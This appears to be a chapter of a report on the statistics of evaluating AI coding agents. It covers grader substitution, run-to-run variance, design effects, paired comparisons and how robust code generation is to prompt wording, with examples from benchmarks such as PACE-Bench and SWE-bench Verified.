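When the grader is replaced, models with nearly equal scores are the most likely to change places. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 combinations of a model and an agent program on office tasks. With a different grader, strong combinations stayed near the top and weak ones near the bottom, but the middle of the ranking shifted. It shifted more for slides, web pages and other work that the grader judged from images than for text. The researchers advise against mixing scores from different graders in one ranking.

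Replacing the grader can even change which model ranks first. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether assistants offer useful help that nobody asked for. GPT-5.5 came first when GPT-5.4 was the grader, but Qwen3.5-397B came first on the same 50 dialogues under two graders from other companies. GPT-5.4 may score a model from its own family higher, although a small difference between the two leaders would also explain the change.

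Agreement between graders doesn't show that they are right, either. In EnterpriseClawBench, the scores of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had a rank correlation of 0.918 on text and 0.866 on visual work, where 1 means that two graders put everything in the same order. When the researchers compared Sonnet 4.6 with people on 24 cases of each kind, the correlation was 0.790 for text but −0.259 for visual work. With only 24 cases, the visual result could reflect no relationship or a weak positive one, but not agreement as close as that between the two models. Both models may have applied similar wrong criteria for good slides. Testing the visual grader only by substituting another model would have missed its disagreement with people.

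### Replacing one kind of evidence with another

A new grader can also measure something different. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a vague request for a program and lets them ask a simulated user for details. Its 480 tasks come from open-source projects. The researchers run tests on the finished software, and a language model separately reads its code and scores how closely its behaviour and structure match those of the original project.

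| Model | Tests passed | Similarity score from reading the code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.2% | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.0% | 18.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.6% | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.8% | 22.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.8% | 11.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest similarity score but ranks fifth in the tests. It leads Claude Opus 4.8 by only 0.3 points in similarity, so the two are practically tied, but their test scores differ by 16 points.

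Errors in building or running the software may explain this. In the researchers' list of failures, such errors left at least one set of tests with no output in 127 of the 480 projects by Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 25 by Claude Opus 4.8. One such error can make every test in a set fail, even when the code reads like a reasonable version of the original.

Neither column directly measures the share of requirements met. The similarity score compares the code with one particular program, so it can penalise a different design that works. The tests can fail for reasons unrelated to the requirements. For example, MiniMax-M2.5 did not supply the script that starts the tests in 189 of its projects, so the software failed regardless of what else it could do. A customer might not need that script, but would notice if the program did not start.

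## Repeating the same evaluation with nothing changed

Running an evaluation twice with the same specification, generator, grader and instructions usually produces different scores, because the generator writes different software each time and the grader may judge the same software differently.

A language model writes one token at a time and normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely one, but small rounding differences on the server can still change the output. A coding agent magnifies these differences, because opening a different file early can affect everything it does afterwards.

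In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary when the same evaluation is repeated on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of twelve combinations of model, agent program and temperature ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier, and with one agent program it lowered the average score of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%.

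### Three executions and three gradings

An evaluator can separate the two sources of chance by generating the software several times and grading one version several times. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* reports such an experiment on PACE-Bench, the benchmark of 43 company coding tasks with 750 requirement items. Qwen3.7-Max attempted all the tasks three times. The grader judged each set of patches (code changes) and then judged the first set two more times.

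| | First score | Second score | Third score | Average spread per task | Average gap between a task's best and worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three executions | 66.70 | 65.44 | 65.37 | 8.77 | 16.34 |
| Three gradings of the first execution | 66.70 | 66.47 | 66.40 | 2.36 | 4.46 |

The spread is the standard deviation of a task's three scores, averaged over the 43 tasks. It is 3.7 times larger for executions than for gradings, so most of the random variation comes from the generator. The execution spread in the first row also includes some variation from the grader, because each execution had its own grading. Subtracting the square of the grading spread from the square of the execution spread (8.77² − 2.36² ≈ 71) and taking the square root gives about 8.4 points for the generator alone.

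The average score hardly changes between runs because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. If the tasks vary independently, a spread of 8.77 points per task gives a spread of about 1.3 points (8.77/√43) in the average over the 43 tasks.

The complete delivery rate is less steady. In the three gradings of the same patches, 3, 2 and 3 of the 43 tasks counted as complete, giving rates of 7.0%, 4.7% and 7.0%.

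### Steady averages and changing requirements

Suppose a generator builds the booking application three times and each version meets three of the five functional items:

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, no overlapping bookings | Met | Met | Met |
| R2, room freed | Met | Unmet | Met |
| R2, emails | Met | Met | Unmet |
| R2, log | Unmet | Met | Unmet |
| R5, calendar | Unmet | Unmet | Met |
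| Score | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The score is the same in all three runs, but only R1 is met every time. The third version doesn't send cancellation emails even though the first does, so a company would be wrong to expect them from every version based on the first.

Qwen3.7-Max's results on PACE-Bench show the same pattern. It fully met 53.3% of the items in the first run, 68.4% in at least one run and 33.2% in all three. This means 35.2% of the items, about 264, were fully met in some runs but not others, although the average score varied by only 1.3 points. The grader caused some of these changes. The results were still far from random. If every item had an independent 53.3% chance of being met in each run, about 90% would be met at least once and 15% every time.

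Bjarnason and colleagues counted whole tasks in the same way, over five attempts:

| | Average single run | Solved at least once in five attempts | Solved in all five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The middle column is useful to someone who can make several attempts and recognise a good one, while the last column matters more to someone who will make one attempt and needs it to work. "Met at least once" needs more caution when applied to individual requirements, because different programs may have met different requirements. In the booking example it gives 100%, although no version meets more than 60%. Qwen3.7-Max's 68.4% likewise combines items from three sets of patches, which would have to be merged to deliver them all.

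A steady average also hid unstable tasks in *AgentLens* (2026). Five runs of GLM-5.1 under the same conditions gave an average quality index of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet of 32 combinations of a coding scenario and a type of user, 15 passed the formal checks in every run, one always failed, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Evaluators therefore have to publish results for each item as well as the average to show which requirements are unreliable.

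### Graders that change their verdicts

For *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke reran the grader of Arena-Hard in October 2026. In this benchmark, a language model judges which of two answers is better, not whether software meets its requirements. GPT-4.1 graded the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts three times, at temperature 0 and with the same instructions.

GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100 in three runs, so a rerun moved the aggregate by about one point. But on average, 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between two runs. Between the first two, the outcomes for 105 prompts changed, 56 in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 in o3-mini's, so the aggregate barely moved. Even small changes in the aggregate can affect a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard, and GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models.

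The 21.2% would be a poor estimate for a requirement grader. Yorke chose two closely matched models, so many of the decisions were close. Each outcome also combines two verdicts, one for each order of the answers. Most changes were between a win and a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one model winning to the other. Where the grader had no overall preference, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% where its preference was strongest. A requirement grader may similarly switch most often between "met" and "partly met". On PACE-Bench, repeated gradings switched between "met" and "unmet" in only 0.22% of comparisons.

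Other graders are much more repeatable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four graders ten times each at temperature 0, again on ratings and comparisons of answers, and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed. But a repeatable grader isn't necessarily accurate, since one that answers "met" to everything would never change a verdict.

In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, a model judged 400 patches five times with the same checklists, and its five verdicts on a criterion were not unanimous in 4.8% of cases. A patch's score had a standard deviation of about 2 points when the patch was regraded with the same checklist, and about 8 points across different checklists written for the same task. If a new checklist is written for each run of an evaluation, the checklist is a third source of random variation between runs.

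Verdicts can also vary by chance when the grader runs the software. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to make scientific programs faster while keeping their results correct. It tested 173 finished programs twice, and 10 got different verdicts in the two tests. Seven of these had numerical errors within the permitted limit in one test and above it in the other, and three failed to run in one of the tests. Many of the tests draw new inputs each time, so a program close to the limit can pass with one set and fail with the next.

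### Why 750 items are not 750 observations

Verdicts on the same task tend to resemble each other because failures cluster, as they did in the browser games of GameASG-Bench. Once an evaluator knows that a program failed ten items, the verdict on the eleventh is easier to predict and so adds less information. Similarly, we would learn less about a city from surveying 750 people in 43 households than from surveying 750 people in different households, because people who live together tend to resemble each other.

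The *design effect* measures how much information this loses. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the idea comes from Kish's work on surveys in 1965. For *m* items per task, with a correlation of *r* between verdicts on the same task:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information. PACE-Bench has 750 items across 43 tasks, or about 17.4 per task. If *r* is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 16.4 × 0.3 ≈ 5.9, so the 750 items carry as much information as about 126 independent ones. The last column below gives the 95% margin of error for Qwen3.7-Max's first run, in which it met 53.3% of items.

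| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 750 | ±3.6 points |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 284 | ±5.8 points |
| 0.3 | 5.9 | 126 | ±8.7 points |
| 1 | 17.4 | 43 | ±14.9 points |

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but it is roughly consistent with the published results. The standard error of Qwen3.7-Max's average score, calculated over tasks, is 3.45 points. If all items were independent, it would be about 1.4 points, estimated from the model's score and its share of fully met items. The squared ratio of the two standard errors is about 6, close to the design effect for *r* = 0.3. This is only a rough check, because the items have different weights and tasks have different numbers of items.

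The correlation can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions per rule, and the correlation between questions from the same rule is close to 0.9. The design effect is about 40, which widens the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5.

### Intervals, repeats and paired comparisons

An evaluator can allow for correlated items without estimating *r*. If every task has equal weight, the standard error is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For Qwen3.7-Max this gives a 95% interval of about 60 to 74, whereas treating the items as independent gives about 64 to 70. If the score pools all items, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group. In its examples from language-model benchmarks, clustered standard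 errors were up to three times as large as ordinary ones.

A confidence interval computed across tasks accounts for the choice of tasks and the randomness in generating and grading one solution per task. It does not account for systematic errors, such as a grader that always rejects an unusual but valid design.

Generating software several times for each task shows which requirements are met reliably, but it does little to narrow this interval, and adding new tasks would help more. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies the design effect to repeated runs of the same task. On PACE-Bench, roughly 85% of the variation in Qwen3.7-Max's task scores is between tasks rather than between runs. Three runs of 43 tasks therefore give about as much information as 129/(1 + 2 × 0.85), or 48, independent tasks.

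Repeated runs are much more useful when an evaluator compares two generators on the same tasks. The evaluator subtracts one generator's score from the other's on each task and calculates the standard error of these differences. Because a hard task tends to lower both scores, subtracting removes much of the variation caused by task difficulty. The remaining variation is largely run-to-run chance, which averaging several runs can reduce.

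*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example using HumanEval, which has 164 exercises. If two models each solve about half of the exercises and the evaluator compares single runs without pairing the results, a difference must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing the results or averaging many answers per exercise reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

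GLM-5.2 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen3.7-Max on PACE-Bench. The standard error of that difference is about 5.1 points without pairing the scores by task. With pairing, it would be about 3.6 points if the two models' task scores had a correlation of 0.5. Both standard errors are larger than the lead, so the result doesn't establish that GLM-5.2 is better.

The evaluator also has to divide the budget between generations and gradings. The spreads from PACE-Bench give a rough estimate of how much chance remains in a task's average score:

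| Repeats per task | Remaining spread |
|---|---|
| One generation, graded once | 8.8 points |
| One generation, graded three times | 8.6 points |
| Three generations, each graded once | 5.1 points |
| Three generations, each graded three times | 4.9 points |

For estimating the average score, extra generations are clearly a better use of money here than extra gradings of each output. The balance may differ elsewhere. In *Accelerate Bench*, differences between repeated gradings accounted for about a third of the variance between GPT-6 Astra's runs, though Liu and colleagues estimated this from only three runs. Grading each output several times is more useful when developers will act on individual verdicts, because it shows which verdicts are unstable. It cannot correct a mistake that the grader makes every time, and most of the errors in Mahmud's study of circuit designs were of this kind.

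The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. In *EvoWeb*, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.001 apart, but each model's score had a standard deviation of about 0.025 over three runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of a model and an agent program 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The researchers estimated that reliably comparing the agents would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

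Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made three attempts, rejected any that broke the task's data rules, and kept the best of the rest, judged on separate evaluation data. The result was reliably better than a single attempt. A team that only wants one good program therefore needs far fewer runs than a team that wants to know which generator is better.

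## Experiments that change the prompt given to the code generator

Two people who want the same application will describe it in different words. One might write R1 as "The application refuses a booking that overlaps an existing booking of the same room", and the other as "Never let two meetings use one room at the same time". If a generator prevents double bookings when given one of these sentences but not the other, its requirement score depends partly on who wrote the specification. Researchers study this by changing the prompt, generating the software again and running the same tests.

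| Change to the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording or format | R1 in other words, or the five requirements as a table |
| Typing errors and other noise | "The aplication refuses a boking that overlaps an existing one" |
| Added or removed requirements | A new rule that nobody can book more than six weeks ahead |

A *prompt perturbation* is a change to the prompt, such as a rewording or a few typing errors, that is meant to preserve its meaning. A competent programmer would still build the same application, so a generator that does worse after such a change is fragile. Adding or removing a requirement changes the task itself, so a different score is not a sign of fragility. SWE-Clar and ICAE-Bench change the task in this way when they vary how much detail about the requirements the generator receives.

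### Averages, worst cases and distances

The simplest measure of fragility is the spread, which is the standard deviation of the pass rates across equivalent prompts. It misses changes that cancel out. Suppose two generators attempt ten tasks with the original prompts and three rewordings:

| | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Average pass rate | Tasks passed with every prompt |
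|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that generator A fails | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks that generator B fails | 9, 10 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 9, 10 | 80% | 40% |

Both generators pass 80% of the tasks with every prompt, so each has a spread of zero. But generator B passes different tasks with different prompts, and only tasks 5 to 8 pass with all of them. Its *worst-case pass rate*, which counts a task only if it passes with every prompt, is therefore 40%.

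Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, express the loss as a share of the original pass rate:

robust drop = (original pass rate − worst-case pass rate) / original pass rate

This is zero for generator A and (80 − 40)/80, or 50%, for generator B. They also count the tasks whose result changes in either direction. With rewording 1, generator B fails two tasks it passed with the original prompts and passes two it failed, so its result changes on 40% of tasks while its pass rate stays the same.

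Another approach is to measure how much a prompt must change before the generated program behaves differently. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, generate many paraphrases of a task and sort them by distance from the original text. They give these to the model, closest first, until it writes a program that behaves differently from the one for the original prompt. The result for the task is the distance to that paraphrase, and a short distance indicates a fragile model.

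Random variation between runs can make a generator look fragile on the worst-case and distance measures. If a generator passes a task 90% of the time regardless of wording, it will pass all five variants only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An evaluator therefore needs to run the original prompt as many times as the variants and compare the two sets of results, as *JudgeSense* did for changes to the grader's prompt. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) also separates the effect of a change from chance, but it varies the existing code in a repository rather than the prompt.

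### Formats and rewritten prompts

In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) compared five versions of the 164 HumanEval exercises. One version was the original text, and three put that text into formats that label each part of the task, such as the description and the examples. For the fifth, they told a small language model, Mistral 7B, to make the descriptions clearer and more helpful. GPT-4o then attempted each of the 820 prompts ten times.

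| Version of the prompts | Average pass rate | Tasks that passed all ten times | Tasks that never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 90.1% | 79.9% | 4.9% |
| Markdown | 89.0% | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Original | 88.6% | 75.0% | 3.7% |
| YAML | 87.3% | 73.2% | 5.5% |
| Rewritten by Mistral 7B | 74.8% | 63.4% | 18.3% |

The four versions with the same wording scored within three points of each other, so format made little difference. GPT-4o did much worse on the rewritten prompts, but the rewriting may have changed their meaning. About 30 tasks never passed after the rewriting, compared with about six before it. If Mistral dropped a condition or changed an example, GPT-4o could have followed the new prompt exactly and still failed the old tests. Those failures would then be due to changed requirements rather than changed wording. Comparing the rewritten descriptions of the 30 tasks with the originals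 would show how many failed for this reason.

Thureck and colleagues ran the experiment in July 2025, when GPT-4o was already more than a year old. *A Requirements-Aware Prompting Framework for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a University of Gothenburg thesis, includes a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1. It compares ordinary prompts with structured ones that tell the model to watch for ambiguous, incomplete, inconsistent or unverifiable requirements. The structured prompts did not significantly improve pass rates on HumanEval or on 413 tasks from MBPP.

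The thesis also tried to test the effect of poor requirements on the MBPP tasks, but the results are weak evidence because the supposedly degraded tasks kept their full descriptions and examples. The models still had everything they needed.

Given 1,000 requirements from real specifications, the models almost never reported a problem with a requirement under ordinary prompts, but did so in 63% to 73% of cases under structured prompts. The structured prompts told the models when to report a problem instead of writing code, so this change does not make the models fragile. Reporting a problem would still lower a requirement score, because a grader that checks software would find none.

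### Ten ways to ask for reliable code

In *RobuNFR*, an added requirement and a change of wording occur in the same experiment. Lin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RobuNFR*, asked four models to write short Python functions, first with no further demands and then with a request for good design, readability, reliability or speed. They used ten wordings of each request, which a language model had generated as equivalents. The results for reliability on MBPP show how much the models differed:

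| Model | Pass rate without the request | Average pass rate with the request | Spread across the ten wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.8% | 42.9% | 13.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 71.6% | 0.9 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.0% | 69.3% | 1.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.4% | 47.5% | 4.2 points |

The largest loss was on a version of MBPP with more tests, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's pass rate fell from 52.9% to 32.0%. The paper's headline figure of 39% is this 21-percentage-point loss expressed as a relative decline.

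The average pass rate fell mainly because the prompt added a new requirement, so the fall is weak evidence of fragility. The models did respond to the request. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's MBPP code went from 0.04 to 1.1 exception-handling statements per ten lines. But the tests still checked only the original function. A program that catches a bad input and returns an error message might be more reliable and still fail a test that expects a different result.

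The last column is better evidence of fragility. Across all the models, benchmarks and requests, the spread averaged 2.48 points, compared with 0.48 without a request. In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo had to count the *n*-digit numbers that start or end with 1. It wrote a correct formula when told to keep performance in mind, but when told to "optimize for performance", it wrote one that gives 28 for two-digit numbers instead of 18.

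Some of the spread reflects real differences in meaning, because the wordings are not all quite equivalent. Most of the reliability prompts tell the model to use several ways of handling errors, but one tells it to "investigate" them and another to "evaluate" them. A request for "minimal resource consumption" could also lead to different code from a request for speed. All four models are now old, and even among them, GPT-4o's reliability results varied much less than GPT-3.5-turbo's.

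### Typing errors and replaced words

Rabbi and colleagues changed the prompts for 164 short tasks in Java, C++ and JavaScript in 29 ways. Some changes introduced typing errors, such as "filher" for "filter". Others replaced words with synonyms, renamed functions, added blank lines or rearranged code that the model had to complete. The researchers made five versions of each prompt with each kind of change and tested six small models: two sizes each of InCoder and CodeGen, plus Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder.

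All six models did worse when every version had to pass. The worst-case pass rate of the smallest model, InCoder-1B, fell by up to 90% on Java when the task description changed. Changes to the format or to the existing code lowered pass rates less. When a task counted as passed if three of the five versions passed, the results changed on roughly 5% to 20% of tasks, and some Java pass rates rose slightly. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Asking Magicoder to repair the altered descriptions before writing code helped little.

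The worst-case figures probably overstate the effect of the changes. The models generated code at a temperature of 0.2, so the same prompt could produce different programs. Some kinds of change produced five identical versions of a prompt, and any disagreement among the programs generated from those versions must be due to chance.

Replacing words automatically can also change a prompt's meaning. Rabbi and colleagues had two people rate 300 pairs of original and altered prompts, and the average similarity was about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Paul and colleagues replaced words with others that occur in similar contexts, and some of the resulting paraphrases are plainly different requests. For example, a task to replace a character in a text became "replace a specified protagonist while another character".

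Paul and colleagues applied this method to 900 short Java tasks. On average, the models' programs began to behave differently after two to three words of the prompt had changed, and after fewer changes on complex tasks. The new behavior was not necessarily wrong, because the researchers compared each program with the one generated from the original prompt. A paraphrase that led the model to correct an earlier mistake would also count as a failure.

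Chance could also end the search early. The models received about 14 or 15 prompts per task before a program behaved differently. If a model's programs behaved differently in about 7% of repeated runs, the search would end after a similar number of prompts even if the wording had no effect. The paper dates from November 2026, but its models (Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon) are among the oldest in any of these studies.

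### Different code that meets the same requirement

Some researchers compare the code itself instead of testing it. *Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2026) introduced typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases into 62 programming tasks and measured how similar the new code's structure was to the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or early 2025.

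Similarity fell to about 0.3 when typing errors affected 60% of the characters, which makes a prompt nearly unreadable. Synonyms and paraphrases lowered it less. The researchers state that they did not test whether the code was correct, and low similarity does not mean that the code fails more requirements. Two programs could meet R1 with quite different code, one by comparing a new booking with every existing one and the other by having the database reject overlapping times. Conversely, changing a single "less than" sign to "less than or equal to" could make a program reject back-to-back meetings.

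Code for old exercises from the website LeetCode was the most stable, probably because the models had seen those exercises in training. On open-ended tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, programs generated from the unaltered prompt had a similarity of only 0.7, and changing 10% of the prompt reduced this to below 0.5. HumanEval and MBPP are also old and public, so results on them may understate how much wording matters for a new specification.

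### The same requirements after a change of mind

In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents produce the same software when different conversations lead to the same final requirements. They took five small changes from public software projects. In one, the software had to report an error if a required password or key was missing, but not if an optional one was. The agent received these rules either directly or after a message asking for the old behaviour. In other versions, the conversation repeated the rules, introduced them one at a time or withdrew a temporary request.

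Seven models, including GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, ran in two agent programs. They met all the tested requirements in 78.8% of runs with the direct request and in an average of 78.7% with the four other conversations. These rates are nearly the same, as in the example of generator B, but of 100 sets of runs in which the direct request succeeded, 35 had a failure in at least one of the other conversations.

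It is unclear how many of these 35 failures are due to chance, because Wu and colleagues did not compare them with repeated runs of the direct request. Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified give a rough idea of how often chance alone causes failures. With nothing changed, 23% of Devstral-2's successes and 55% of DeepSWE-preview's would have been followed by at least one failure in four further attempts. Those tasks and models were different, but 35% is within that range. Simply repeating the rules led to the most failures (19), more than replacing an old rule (8), which also suggests that chance played a part.

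The experiment also tested a plain rewording of the direct request, which lowered the success rate by 3.1 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 10.9 points to a gain of 5.6. This is some of the best available evidence on rewording for recent coding agents, but with only five tasks, the result is compatible with no effect or a fairly large one.

### Adding one paragraph

The clearest effect of changing the prompt comes from an experiment that deliberately changed the requirements. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM-5.3, to write network programs from a functional and a security specification, and then attacked the finished programs.

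One of these was a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. An attacker who cannot see the resolver's question may try to send it a forged answer. In a known defence called 0x20, the resolver asks for the name with random capital letters, such as "eXamPLe.cOm", and rejects any answer that does not repeat them exactly, so the attacker would have to guess the pattern.

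The security specification did not ask for this defence. Fourteen models each wrote three resolvers, and all 42 lacked it. The researchers then added one paragraph requiring it, changed nothing else, and had the models write the resolvers again. The control was a requirement already in the specification, a limit on how long the resolver may keep an answer.

| Attack | Succeeded before the new paragraph | Succeeded after it |
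|---|---|---|
| Answer with the wrong capital letters | 42 of 42 programs | 13 of 38 programs |
| Answer with an excessive storage time | 10 of 41 programs | 9 of 38 programs |

After the new paragraph was added to the prompt, the success rate of the attack it addresses fell from 100% to about a third. A fall this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹). The control barely changed, which suggests that the paragraph did not simply make the models more careful about security in general. However, the experiment had too few programs to detect a change in the control smaller than about 19 percentage points in either direction.

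With the new specification, five models went from three vulnerable programs each to none, while Kimi 2.6 and MiniMax 2.5 still left the defence out or got it wrong every time. DeepSeek Pro 4 ran out of time in all three attempts, and one other program had no clear verdict. The share of vulnerable programs is 31% if these four cases are all counted as not vulnerable, and 40% if they are all counted as vulnerable.

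When the researchers asked what security checks a DNS resolver needs, without naming any, 13 of the 14 models mentioned this defence in at least one of three answers. The 42 programs without it therefore show how much the generated code depends on the specification, rather than a gap in the models' knowledge. An evaluator who listed the defence as a requirement would have marked it unmet in every program, although nobody had asked for it. The 13 failures after the new paragraph was added can be attributed to the generators.

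Li and colleagues also tried making a stated requirement more concrete. The specification already told the resolver to ignore information from servers that had no authority to give it. The researchers added a worked example of an attack that uses such information, then had the four Claude models write new programs. The attack succeeded against 2 of the 12 programs written without the example and 2 of the 12 written with it. Twelve programs are too few to detect a small improvement, so clearer wording may still help a little.

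Finally, the researchers deleted requirements from the specification of a program that reassembles fragmented data. With the full specification, 9 of 378 attacks succeeded. Without a rule about overlapping fragments, 21 of 349 succeeded, and some of the additional successes involved a different rule that was still in the specification. When they deleted that other rule instead, 18 of 351 succeeded. Removing one requirement may make a model handle the others worse, but the evidence is weak. The differences are no longer significant after correcting for the roughly ten tests the researchers ran, and nine attacks on the same generated program are not independent observations.

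### From short functions to whole specifications

Most of these studies use small tasks, and many use old models.

| Study | Software requested | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbi and colleagues | 164 short functions in three languages | InCoder, CodeGen, Magicoder, Qwen2.5-Coder |
| Lin and colleagues | 591 short Python functions | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 |
| Thureck and colleagues | 164 short Python functions | GPT-4o |
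| Paul and colleagues | 900 short Java tasks | Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2, Falcon |
| Paleyes and colleagues | 62 exercises and small programs | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | 5 changes to existing projects | Seven models, most of them from 2026 |
| Li and colleagues | 4 network programs of about 220 lines | 15 models, most of them from 2026 |

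The experiments on network programs come closest to testing whole specifications, but they mainly changed what the specification required. None of these studies reworded a specification with dozens of requirements, kept its meaning and then judged every requirement again. Without such an experiment, we can't tell how much a requirement score on PACE-Bench or SWE-Clar depends on the wording, or whether the ranking of two generators would reverse if someone else had written the specifications.

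The results for short functions don't show, even roughly, how sensitive the outcome is to changes in a long specification. It may be less sensitive, because a long specification mentions the same feature in several places and a coding agent can examine the existing code and test its own work. Or it may be more sensitive, because one misread sentence about how bookings are stored could cause several requirements to fail at once.

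If scores vary by chance between runs as much as Qwen3.7-Max's did on PACE-Bench, an evaluator would need nearly 50 runs with each prompt wording to reliably detect a five-point effect on one specification. Running each wording once on all 43 tasks could reveal an average effect of about five points, but not the effects of a wording that raises scores on some specifications and lowers them equally on others.
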